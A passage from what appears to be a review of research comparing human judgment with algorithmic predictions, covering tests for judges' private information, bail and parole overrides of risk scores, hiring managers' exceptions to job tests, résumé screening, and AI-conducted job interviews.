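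The test can miss private information that is correlated with the records. If defendants with long records also tend to look agitated in the courtroom, the model's estimate of how the judge responds to record length will include some of her response to agitation. The test can also find private information where there is none, if the model is too crude. A judge who treats old offenses as harmless only when a clean decade followed them is using information in the records, but if the model fails to learn this pattern, she will appear to have private information. And a judge who does worse than the model of her own decisions may still have useful private information, if groundless overrides cancel the gains from it.

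Angelova and colleagues sorted judges into two groups by performance against the algorithm before running the test, so it is not very surprising that the better group beat its model and the other group did worse than its own. The two models did about equally well, which is more informative because it means the gap between the groups can't come from how the judges weighed the records. A judge's performance in the first half of her cases also predicted her performance in the second half, which makes luck an unlikely explanation for the whole gap.

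### Swapping decisions between matched cases

People can have valuable private information and still predict worse than a model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity, an unrecorded quantity and random noise. The algorithm sees only the recorded quantity and uses it precisely. The expert sees both quantities, but she reduces each to "high" or "low" and adds noise of her own. Her predictions can easily be less accurate than the algorithm's, even after rescaling.

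Alur and colleagues devised a test that can detect what she adds. The null hypothesis is that once we know X, her decision D carries no further information about the outcome Y. To test it, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. He finds pairs of cases with identical or nearly identical records.
2. For each pair, he flips a coin and swaps the two human decisions if it lands heads.
3. He adds up the errors in the resulting data set and repeats the shuffle many times, say 1,000.
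4. He counts how often a shuffled data set has as few errors as the real one.

If a doctor's admission decisions depend only on the records and noise, her choice between two patients with matching records is arbitrary, and swapping the decisions within such pairs should not change the number of errors on average. If her real decisions have fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled versions, she was telling apart patients who look the same in the records.

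For yes-or-no decisions, most pairs don't affect the test. Swapping the two decisions in a pair changes the number of errors only if the physician admitted one patient and not the other, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. Suppose 10 of 500 pairs are like this, and the physician admitted the right patient in nine of them. Chance alone would produce at least nine right choices about 1% of the time, so this would be fairly strong evidence that the physician knew something. The conclusion doesn't depend on how much worse it is to send a sick patient home than to admit a healthy one, because a wrong choice within such a pair produces one error of each kind.

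If the patients' records match exactly, a positive result applies to every algorithm trained on those records, because none can distinguish between patients with identical records. If researchers instead match patients only on a model's score, a positive result shows only that the human adds something to that model, and she may be adding a better reading of the records rather than private information.

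Exact matches are hard to find when the records contain many variables. With imperfect matches, the physician may have treated two patients differently because of small recorded differences, and the test may wrongly find private information. Alur and colleagues prove that

false-positive rate ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

where α is the significance level, L is the number of pairs and K is the number of shuffles. ε measures the mismatch in the worst pair. It is the distance from 50% of the chance that the two decisions would fall the way they did and not the other way round, if only the records and noise mattered. With exact matches ε is zero. With 100 pairs and an ε of only 0.001, the middle term is already 9.5 percentage points, and with 500 pairs it is 39. This is an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower, but it shows why adding pairs can weaken the guarantee even as it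 makes the test more sensitive.

A positive result can also occur when physicians have noticed nothing about individual patients beyond what is in the records. For example, if one hospital receives sicker patients than the records suggest and also admits more people of every kind, decisions will predict outcomes within matched pairs from different hospitals. Matching within hospitals would avoid this. Alur and colleagues also caution that their test does not account for decisions that change the outcome, as when admission itself prevents a death.

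The swap test needs outcomes for people on both sides of the decision, so it would not work directly for bail. Alur and colleagues applied it to emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, using 3,617 cases from 2014 to 2018. They found strong evidence that doctors' admission decisions reflected information beyond the nine inputs to a standard risk score. The problem of selective labels was greatly reduced because the researchers could observe whether patients who went home came back within 30 days, and because a different specialist usually decided whether admitted patients needed urgent treatment.

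### Measuring how much a decision adds

With enough cases, the swap test will produce a small p-value even if the human's private information is trivial. To decide whether to keep a human in the process, an agency would also want to know how much her information is worth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, estimate this as the extra payoff that a perfect Bayesian could get from seeing the human's decision, D, as well as the model's prediction, A. Their measure is close to Amin and colleagues' marginal value, v(H | A), but it uses D, which researchers can observe, in place of everything the human knows.

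The researcher trains one model to predict the outcome from A alone and another from A and D together. For each case, the researcher finds the action with the highest expected payoff under each model and scores both actions against what really happened. The average difference between the scores is the estimate. The calculation treats the models' predictions as true probabilities, so Guo and colleagues advise testing the models on cases they weren't trained on and checking that, for instance, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

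How much the human's decisions are worth depends on the payoff. In the earlier example, 1,000 people all have a score of 20%, and the 100 with a cue have a true risk of 65%. If the human acts on exactly those 100, using her decisions reduces errors from 200 to 170, or by 0.03 per person. Now suppose she also acts on 60 of the others at random. Of the 160 people she picks, 74, or about 46%, will have the outcome. That is below the example's 50% threshold for acting, so a perfect Bayesian would ignore her decisions, and they are worth nothing under this payoff. They still contain information, because the risk is 46% among the people she picks and 15% among the rest. Using them to make forecasts would lower the expected squared error from 0.160 to 0.147. They would also be useful if a missed case were twice as bad as a needless action, because it would then be worth acting on all 160.

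When the right payoff is unclear, Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis over all proper scoring rules, which score forecasts in ways that give forecasters no reason to misstate the probability they believe. They also define a version of the measure for a single observed value of a signal. An agency could use it to check whether a screener's "screen out" is more informative than a "screen in".

As with Amin and colleagues' measure, a real team may gain much less. But in a crowdsourced experiment, Guo and colleagues found that people improved more with a model that could add more to their own judgments, which suggests that the measure tracks something useful in practice. Because the measure infers a person's information from her decisions, it cannot detect facts that she knows but never acts on. It also counts a better reading of the records as private information unless the researcher adds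 X to the baseline alongside A.

### When the decision-maker has another aim

Suppose a judge releases a man because he is the only person looking after his sick mother, whom the records don't mention. The judge thinks he may well miss his court date but decides that the mother matters more. If he does miss it, his release raises the judge's ΔM. The model of the judge can't predict the release, so the predicted-decision test counts it as noise. In a swap test, decisions like this would dilute the evidence that she can predict anything, and Guo and colleagues' measure would value them with a payoff that leaves the mother out. The results would be the same if she had released him because he was a friend's son.

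Omitted objectives can therefore look like error in all of these tests. Angelova and colleagues partly address this by studying a city where the law requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who pursues another aim is at least failing at her legal task. They also repeated the analysis within groups of defendants of similar race, age, education or charge, and with different definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each offense by its cost to society. The results changed little. These checks make it less likely that judges did badly because they cared more about violent crime or favored young defendants, but the checks can't rule out aims that depend on unrecorded facts.

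In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) asks whether any combination of preferences and private information could make a judge's decisions reasonable. If none could, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

The researcher first divides the recorded characteristics into two sets. Some, such as race, age or the type of charge, may affect both the judge's preferences and her estimate of a defendant's risk. Others, such as the number of court dates the defendant has missed before, may affect only her estimate of the risk. The researcher then uses the random assignment of judges to calculate the highest rate at which detained defendants of each kind could have missed court if released, and looks for misrankings among defendants who are alike in the characteristics that may affect the judge's preferences.

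Suppose that among defendants of the same race, age and charge, a judge releases some who have missed many court dates, and 40% of them fail to appear. She also detains some with clean records, at most 25% of whom would have failed to appear. Whether she is strict or lenient with this group, she should have a single risk cutoff for it, releasing people she puts below the cutoff and detaining those above it. If her risk estimates are accurate on average, the people she releases must have an average risk at or below the cutoff, and those she detains must have an average risk at or above it. The cutoff would then have to be both at least 40% and at most 25%, which is impossible. Private information can't explain her choices, because these limits on the averages apply whatever she knew about individuals.

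Rambachan proves that the researcher needs both the restriction on preferences and the limits on the missing outcomes. If every recorded characteristic could affect what the judge wants, she could have a separate cutoff for every kind of defendant, and her choices would make sense as long as the people she detained could have been at least as risky as the similar people she released. If the missing outcomes could be anything, she might have known that everyone she detained would fail to appear. Using New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, he estimates that at least 20% of the judges he studied made systematic prediction mistakes.

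The 20% is a lower bound because the test is very lenient. A judge who passes may have excellent private information, or she may be making mistakes that the bounds are too wide to detect. Failing may mean that the judge is mispredicting or that the researcher was wrong about which characteristics affect her preferences. Rambachan suggests choosing these characteristics based on earlier research or the law, then checking how the results change under other choices.

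A judge won't fail Rambachan's test merely because she is more lenient toward young defendants or harsher toward those charged with violence. However, in his model, private information can change her estimate of the risk but not what she wants. If the judge who released the man with the sick mother often releases people who care for a relative, and such people tend to have missed court before, she could fail the test even though she estimated every risk correctly.

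## Bail judges and risk scores

A bail judge decides whether a person who has just been arrested goes home or waits in jail until the case ends. Her legal aim is usually to get defendants back to court and prevent new crimes while jailing as few people as possible. She isn't supposed to assess guilt or punish anyone. She can release a defendant on his promise to return, add conditions such as check-ins or drug treatment, or set a sum of money and keep him in jail unless he can pay it.

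Angelova and colleagues reproduce the report that a judge received about one defendant. On a scale from 1 to 6, the defendant scored 5 for the risk of missing court and 4 for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommended release with a requirement to report to pretrial services in person. Its inputs included the defendant's age, age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges, and probation or parole status.

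The same report contained facts that the algorithm did not use. The defendant was homeless and faced a charge of endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial services officer had recommended a harsher decision, citing a threat to others, evidence of mental illness, and the defendant's existing pretrial release for similar charges. That last reason was only partly new, because the algorithm already counted pretrial release. A judge who raised her risk estimate for that reason could easily have counted the release twice.

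### Judges without the algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City judges with an algorithm that the judges never saw, using cases from 2008 to 2013. New York law at the time required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained the algorithm to predict missed court dates. They estimated that it could have cut missed dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. The judges had released almost half of the defendants in the algorithm's riskiest 1%, and 56% of that released group missed court.

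To get these estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes of jailed defendants with those of released defendants who had similar records. This method assumes that judges have no useful private information, so they also checked the result in other ways. One check, called contraction, starts with the people whom the most lenient judges released. It showed that the algorithm was better than stricter judges at choosing whom else to jail. In another check, they assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggested, and the gains shrank but did not disappear.

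Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from the records alone, and the model did better than the judges. They concluded that the facts missing from the records had mostly added noise to the judges' decisions.

Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in the same city and years made systematic prediction mistakes. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. He also estimates that letting an algorithm decide only the kinds of cases in which judges made these mistakes would have improved on the judges' decisions.

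Neither study shows how well a judge would do with the algorithm's score in front of her. She might use the score to correct her reading of the records and depart from it only when she knew something that wasn't in them.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who did have the score. Their data come from a large mid-Atlantic city that began giving judges risk scores in the mid-2000s. The data cover 37,855 cases, 27,503 defendants and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. They released the study as a working paper in 2023, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2025 with the same main results.

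The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Judges overrode it in 54% of those cases and in 12% of the cases where it recommended release, for an overall override rate of 18%. The recommendation still influenced them, as the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it switched from release to detention.

The judges' private information in this city was mostly on paper. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video from the jail, the judge typically asked him nothing, and the prosecutor almost never attended. The study is therefore weak evidence about what a judge could learn by questioning a defendant in person.

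Judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. This amounts to about 300 additional offenses a year. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. A judge who released people at random would, on average, have the same misconduct rate as the whole group of defendants, which Angelova and colleagues estimate at 14.7%. The rate among the people the judges released was 15.9%, so those people were slightly riskier than defendants in general. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate per released defendant but increased total misconduct.

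The estimate that 69% of judges did worse than random has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be as low as 42%. The estimate that 90% did worse than the algorithm has a standard error of 6 points, so the share who beat it could be close to zero or above 20%. That share also depends on the algorithm. The city used a simple point system, and when Angelova and colleagues replaced it with a machine-learning model of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues used, the estimated share of judges who did better fell from 10% to 5%.

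### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues classed judges as low-skill if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and classed the rest as high-skill. The high-skill group is therefore larger than the top 10% and probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. Its average misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above. Since the overall average was 2.4 points above, the high-skill group must have handled about a fifth of the cases.

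The two groups used the records in much the same way. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar histories. They also appeared to make the same mistake. Among defendants with the same risk score, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole, although the score already took that status into account.

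The high-skill and low-skill judges differed in what they did beyond the records. Only the high-skill judges did better than the model of their own habits. The low-skill judges' habits in using the records explained only about 0.7 points of their 3.5-point gap with the algorithm.

Some of the rest came from giving the wrong weight to other facts in the report. Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release defendants who were accused of violence against an adult or for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, though these facts did predict misconduct. But when Angelova and colleagues added such facts to the model of the low-skill judges, the explained part of the gap rose only from 0.7 to 1.0 points, and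 both figures are imprecise. Most of the gap looks more like noise than bias, because it didn't come from any consistent pattern in how the judges used the report.

Angelova and colleagues found that shocking cases were one source of noise in judges' decisions. They looked at what happened after a judge handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, and the crime gave almost no information about the next defendants. Yet release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts before returning to normal. They fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. The misconduct rate among the people judges still released did not detectably drop.

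Low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points after such a case, while high-skill judges' rates rose by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points. Both estimates have a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is borderline significant.

The researchers also asked 28 of the judges how much weight they gave to 19 factors when deciding whether to require money for release. The high-skill judges said they gave more weight than the low-skill judges to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, and less to demographics, especially race. Both groups reported using the algorithm's inputs in about the same way. This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is small, and people don't always know or admit what influences them.

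The judges' decisions were consistent with their answers. At the same risk score, high-skill judges were 9.9 percentage points less likely to require money bail, 9.3 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. These conditions may themselves have reduced misconduct, which weakens the evidence that high-skill judges were better at prediction.

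Judges' experience, gender, race, political affiliation, law degrees and past work as prosecutors did not predict whether they were in the high-skill group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but with this many characteristics, one could easily pass a significance test by chance.

### Whether the judges had other aims

A judge might do badly on this measure because she cares more about some kinds of misconduct than others. For instance, she might accept more missed court dates to prevent violence. Angelova and colleagues tested this by weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and an estimated 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they analyzed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every subgroup.

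They also considered whether judges were giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release rates than the algorithm did. But the judges who were fairer by this measure also tended to be more accurate, so a tradeoff between the two is unlikely to explain the poor results.

These checks could still miss aims that depend on unrecorded facts. A judge who knowingly released risky people out of sympathy could even do worse than random without misjudging anyone's risk.

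The checks also don't rule out changes in how strict a judge is from week to week. Suppose a judge ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but releases 90% of them in an ordinary week and 70% in the week after a shocking crime. Her average release rate is 80%, but some of the people she frees in the first week are riskier than some she jails in the second. If the algorithm released the safest 80% every week, it would have a lower misconduct rate. She would look like a poor forecaster when she was only inconsistent, perhaps because she feared blame. But inconsistency can't explain why so many judges did worse than random, since a judge who follows the algorithm's ranking should beat random selection no matter how often she changes her cutoff.

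### Recommendations and the cost of a mistake

Evidence from Kentucky suggests that judges do respond to the risk of blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013. Judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the new recommendations should have made no difference if judges used the algorithm only to improve their predictions.

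Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk ratings, because the new policy also required judges to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she finds that the recommendations themselves increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the cutoff for high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though any judge could see without the algorithm that they were low-risk.

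Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation share the blame for a mistake, such as releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, with whoever designed the recommendation, while judges who override it take all the blame themselves. Albright's data fit this explanation but don't separate blame from other motives. Judges may, for example, have deferred to the recommendation because they saw it as state policy. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the same general problem, in which people treat the recommended action as a default and are reluctant to depart from it.

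A recommendation can keep a judge from using her private information. She may have good reason to think that a defendant rated high-risk will come back to court, but still detain him because she doesn't want to be blamed if she is wrong.

The effect in Kentucky may not have lasted. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) found that the same policy changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

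### The randomized trial in Dane County

In 2017, Dane County, Wisconsin, began a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. For a random half of cases, the judge received the score and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. In the other cases, the same judge decided without the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases in the trial.

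Showing the judge the score had little effect. Her decisions differed from its recommendations in 30% of cases when she couldn't see them and in 24% when she could. Seeing the score did not significantly change how often she required cash bail from people who would not have missed court or committed a crime, or how often she released people who did. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the trial, also found little overall effect. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, March 2026), a review of the wider literature, likewise concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

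Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that automatically following the score's recommendations would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because more people would have had to post cash bail when they didn't need to. A longer preprint of the same paper (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) reports a similar result for Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant.

The two studies measure different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so the comparison depends only on how each ranks defendants. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. The county's rules for turning scores into recommendations were stricter than the judge's decisions, and the comparison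 counts that strictness against the score.

Being stricter tends to add errors when most people would behave well if released. About 25% of the people in the Dane County data were arrested again. If 100 people each have a 25% chance of a new arrest, releasing them all produces about 25 errors and requiring cash bail from them all produces about 75, assuming both kinds of error are equally bad. A score could rank defendants better than the judge does and still lead to more errors if its cutoff is badly chosen.

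The result also depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favored the judge over the score only if an unnecessary demand for cash was at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who failed to appear. For violent crime, which only 5% of people committed, she did better than the score even if an unnecessary demand for cash was only 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who committed a violent crime. The score was not clearly better under any weighting the researchers tried.

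The Dane County judge may have had useful private information, but the trial does not show that she did. She could have beaten the score's recommendations just by being more lenient. In cases where the score recommended cash bail, the researchers found no clear sign that seeing the score helped her choose the right recommendations to override. They also searched for a rule for when she should follow the recommendations. Under the best rule they found, she would follow them only when all of the risk scores were high, and the estimated improvement was very small.

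### Parole officers' overrides

Parole officers make a related decision when they choose how closely to supervise someone released from prison. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people who left Georgia prisons on parole between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm gave each person a risk score from 1 to 10 and recommended standard, high or specialized supervision. Officers could override the recommendation. The researchers focused on 8,352 people whose scores were near a cutoff between two levels. For 15% of them, officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, and for 11% they chose more lenient supervision.

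Within three years, police had arrested 62% of the people for whom officers followed the algorithm, 55% of those whom officers supervised more strictly than it recommended, and 63% of those whom they supervised more leniently. These groups may have differed to begin with, so Assamidanov and Powell used the random assignment of officers to parolees to estimate the effect of the overrides. They conclude that stricter overrides reduced new arrests and that more lenient ones had no significant effect.

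This result favors human discretion more than most of the evidence from bail does. If extra supervision helped the people who got it, and less supervision did no harm to the others, the officers may have known who needed watching. But stricter supervision itself could reduce crime even if officers chose people at random. Lenient overrides might also have done harm that the sample of 941 such cases was too small to detect.

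It is also unclear how much of the officers' judgment came from private information. The people they chose for stricter supervision averaged 1.32 earlier arrests for violence, compared with 0.92 among those for whom they followed the algorithm. Those arrests were already an input to the risk score, so the officers may partly have been giving more weight to violence than the algorithm did. To show that the officers knew something beyond the records, researchers would need to compare the people they chose with others who had the same records and got stricter supervision by chance.

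## Hiring managers and job tests

A manager who interviews a job applicant can learn things that a written test doesn't cover. Suppose an applicant for a call-center job gets a middling score on an online test. In the interview, he says that he left his last two jobs to look after his mother, that she has recovered, and that he lives across the street. The manager may be right to expect him to stay longer than someone with a better score who lives an hour away.

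She may also hire him because they both row. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) mention a case study of elite professional services firms in which shared leisure activities were among the most important influences on hiring. Or she may mistakenly believe that rowers make loyal employees. As with a call screener's override, the records look the same in all three cases.

### What the job test added

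Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job. They could not name the job, but they compare it to data entry, grading standardized tests and call-center work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and likely behavior in job scenarios. An algorithm turned the answers into a color: green for the 48% of applicants with the highest potential, yellow for the next 32% and red for the remaining 20%.

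Before the test was introduced, human resources managers relied on interviews and résumés. Afterwards they also saw the colors, and their firms encouraged them to consider them but let them hire whomever they preferred. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them after testing began. The data predate November 2015, when the study first appeared.

The main outcome is how long each new worker stayed. New workers spent their first several weeks in paid training, so early departures were expensive. The median worker left after 99 days. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

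Each firm introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in tenure at a location that had just started testing with the change over the same months at locations that hadn't. They also adjusted for local unemployment, firm-wide changes in each year and existing trends at each location. Testing lengthened tenure by just over 25% and raised the share of workers who stayed at least a year by 7.5 percentage points. These firms chose to buy the test, so firms that expect less from it might gain less.

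The managers still made the decisions, so the 25% is the difference between managers who had the test and managers who didn't. Whether managers also did better than the test alone depends on what happened when they departed from it.

### Counting exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one does. A simple count would be unfair to a manager who had few green applicants or many jobs to fill. For each manager, location and month, they therefore calculate

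exception rate = [Y × g + R × (g + y)] / (largest possible value of the numerator)

where Y and R are the numbers of yellow and red applicants she hired, and g and y are the numbers of green and yellow applicants she passed over. The rate is 0 if she never went against the test and 1 if she did so as often as she could.

Suppose 5 green, 3 yellow and 2 red applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and a yellow. She has made two exceptions, because she passed over two greens for the yellow. The most she could have made is 22, by hiring both reds and two yellows, so her exception rate is 2/22, or 9%. If she had hired two greens, a yellow and a red, her rate would have been 8/22, or 36%.

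The rate averaged 22% across about 3,700 such groups of applicants. Some managers consistently made more exceptions than others, and the study's main test compares these managers.

### Why more exceptions should mean better hires

In the researchers' model, a manager sees the test result and forms her own imperfect impression of the applicant's quality. She also cares about a second trait that is worthless to the firm, and this bias can represent a personal taste or a mistaken belief. She makes more exceptions to the test result when her private information is better or her bias is stronger. If managers differed only in how much they knew, those who made more exceptions would get better hires. So if they get worse hires, some of the exceptions must come from bias or mistakes.

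For example, suppose a well-founded exception brings in a worker who stays 30 days longer than the green applicant would have, while an exception based on taste brings in one who leaves 12 days sooner. A manager who makes ten well-founded exceptions gains the firm 300 days of work. A second manager also makes ten well-founded exceptions, but makes 40 more because she likes the applicants, so the firm gains 300 days and loses 480. She makes more exceptions and gets worse results, even though her private information is just as good.

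Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who made more exceptions tended to hire people who stayed less time. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, her hires' tenures were about 7% shorter, or 6% with the full set of controls. The researchers estimate that tenures would be about 15% longer at a firm staffed by managers at the 10th percentile for exceptions than at one staffed by managers at the 90th. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. The gain was about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but about 9% at one with a rate one standard deviation higher. Some summaries give smaller figures from the 2015 draft. For example, NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports a 15% gain from testing and a 5% loss for each standard deviation increase in exceptions.

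### Could something else explain the shorter tenures?

The data show who was hired but not who received an offer. If a better employer opens nearby, green applicants may turn down offers, so the manager hires yellow applicants, who then leave for the better employer. Her exception rate would be high and her hires' tenures short even if she made no mistakes.

To deal with this, the researchers compared managers at the same location and adjusted for local unemployment. The result also held when they used only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs. These groups accounted for 84% of hires. In a typical group of 260 applicants, about 125 were green and the manager hired about 49 people, so roughly 60% of the green applicants would have had to decline before the manager ran out of them. A difficult labor market is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. Some managers may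 still have discouraged good applicants more than their colleagues did, which would be a problem with recruitment rather than prediction.

A manager might also make exceptions because that month's green applicants were unusually weak. Averaging over a manager's many groups of applicants reduces this problem, since she is unlikely to get weak greens every month. It would be better to know how long the rejected greens would have stayed, but those outcomes are missing because of selective labels.

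Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this by looking at people whom managers passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. If managers had made these exceptions because of good private information, the people they chose first should have stayed longer.

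This is the study's most direct evidence about individual exceptions, but it covers only rejected applicants who were eventually hired. They may have been better than the greens who were never hired, or they may have stayed in the job longer because they had fewer alternatives, as their continued availability suggests.

Managers may also have made exceptions to hire people who would work faster, even if they left sooner. The researchers had data on output per hour, such as calls handled or tests graded, for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 2% of a standard deviation in output for each standard deviation increase in exceptions. This is convincing evidence that managers were not trading tenure for speed, at least at those six firms. It doesn't rule out other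 aims, such as hiring people who are pleasant to work with or who accept night shifts.

The study therefore gives good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes from the firm's point of view. It does not estimate how long workers would have stayed if the test had made every decision, so we can't calculate from it what share of managers did worse than the test, as Angelova and colleagues could for judges. The test also couldn't have made every decision, because with 125 green applicants for 49 jobs, somebody had to choose among applicants with the same color. A manager could use what she learned in interviews to make that choice without making an exception.

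The managers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues caution that private information may be worth more in skilled or collaborative jobs. They suggest that firms could limit exceptions or give managers more feedback about their hires. The economist Alex Frankel developed the idea of limiting exceptions in later theoretical work.

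### Résumé screeners who disagreed with an algorithm

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) studied a more skilled job, software engineering. A large company trained an algorithm on past applications to predict which applicants would receive an offer. In a roughly year-long experiment, the algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved about 800 whose chance of an offer was at least 10%. A random half of these 800 automatically got an interview. Human screeners, who didn't know about the algorithm, decided whether to interview the other half. Cowgill was circulating the study by 2017, so the experiment took place before then.

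The screeners chose to interview about half of the approved applicants in their group. Automatic interviews raised the share by about 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining applicants had withdrawn. The screeners would have rejected these additional interviewees, but 37% of them passed the interviews and received an offer. The interviewers didn't know how anyone had been selected. Cowgill reports that these applicants were 14% more likely to pass than applicants picked by both the algorithm and the screeners, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Those who joined the company also wrote more code.

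Here the screeners' departures from the algorithm clearly made hiring worse, since the company would have missed good engineers. But the screeners had almost no private information. They read the same résumés as the algorithm and did not talk to the applicants, though they could look up an unfamiliar college or ask a friend about it. Cowgill attributes the algorithm's advantage to better weighting of a few facts on the résumé.

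Cowgill also tested whether the screeners' opinions could add anything to the algorithm's ranking. The company told screeners that the algorithm had approved certain applicants, asked whether they agreed, and had them rate each applicant from 1 to 5. These ratings had some power to predict who would pass the interviews, but none once he took the algorithm's ranking into account.

This result may understate what the screeners could have added, because knowing the algorithm's choice seems to have changed their opinions. They agreed with 85% of its choices when they knew them and only 60% when they didn't. Laboratory studies such as *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) examine this influence more closely. Cowgill's 2020 draft also has placeholders where some of the comparisons belong, so its figures deserve more caution than those of a finished paper.

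Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, point out that a résumé algorithm trained only on past successes will keep choosing the kinds of people the firm already knows. They built one that gives extra credit to applicants whose prospects are uncertain, such as those from groups the firm has rarely interviewed, to learn how they do. According to MIT Sloan, the data consist of nearly 90,000 applications to a Fortune 500 company over 40 months, and recruiters rejected roughly 95% of them at the résumé stage. The data predate the paper's first draft of August 2020, though the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 2026.

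Li and colleagues estimate that the firm would have hired a larger share of the people their algorithm chose to interview than of those its recruiters chose. The recruiters did worse by this measure, but they weren't overriding the algorithm, because they never saw its scores. The comparison is also a simulation, because the firm never interviewed most applicants and the researchers had to estimate how they would have done.

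### Recruiters who decide after an AI interview

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI systems that conduct interviews. These systems can collect some of the facts that only a human interviewer could collect before, and they record the conversation.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The trial's registered start date was March 2025, and the first results appeared that August. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, some to an AI voice agent, and some could choose. A human recruiter then reviewed every applicant's interview and standardized test and decided whether to make an offer. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the main results compare the 53,660 applications that the researchers assigned directly to a human or an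 AI interviewer.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants after AI interviews and 8.70% after human ones. The number of workers who stayed at least a month was 17% higher with AI interviews, partly because recruiters made more offers. But among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were also 6% more likely to stay at least a month. In a 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the new hires were no less productive.

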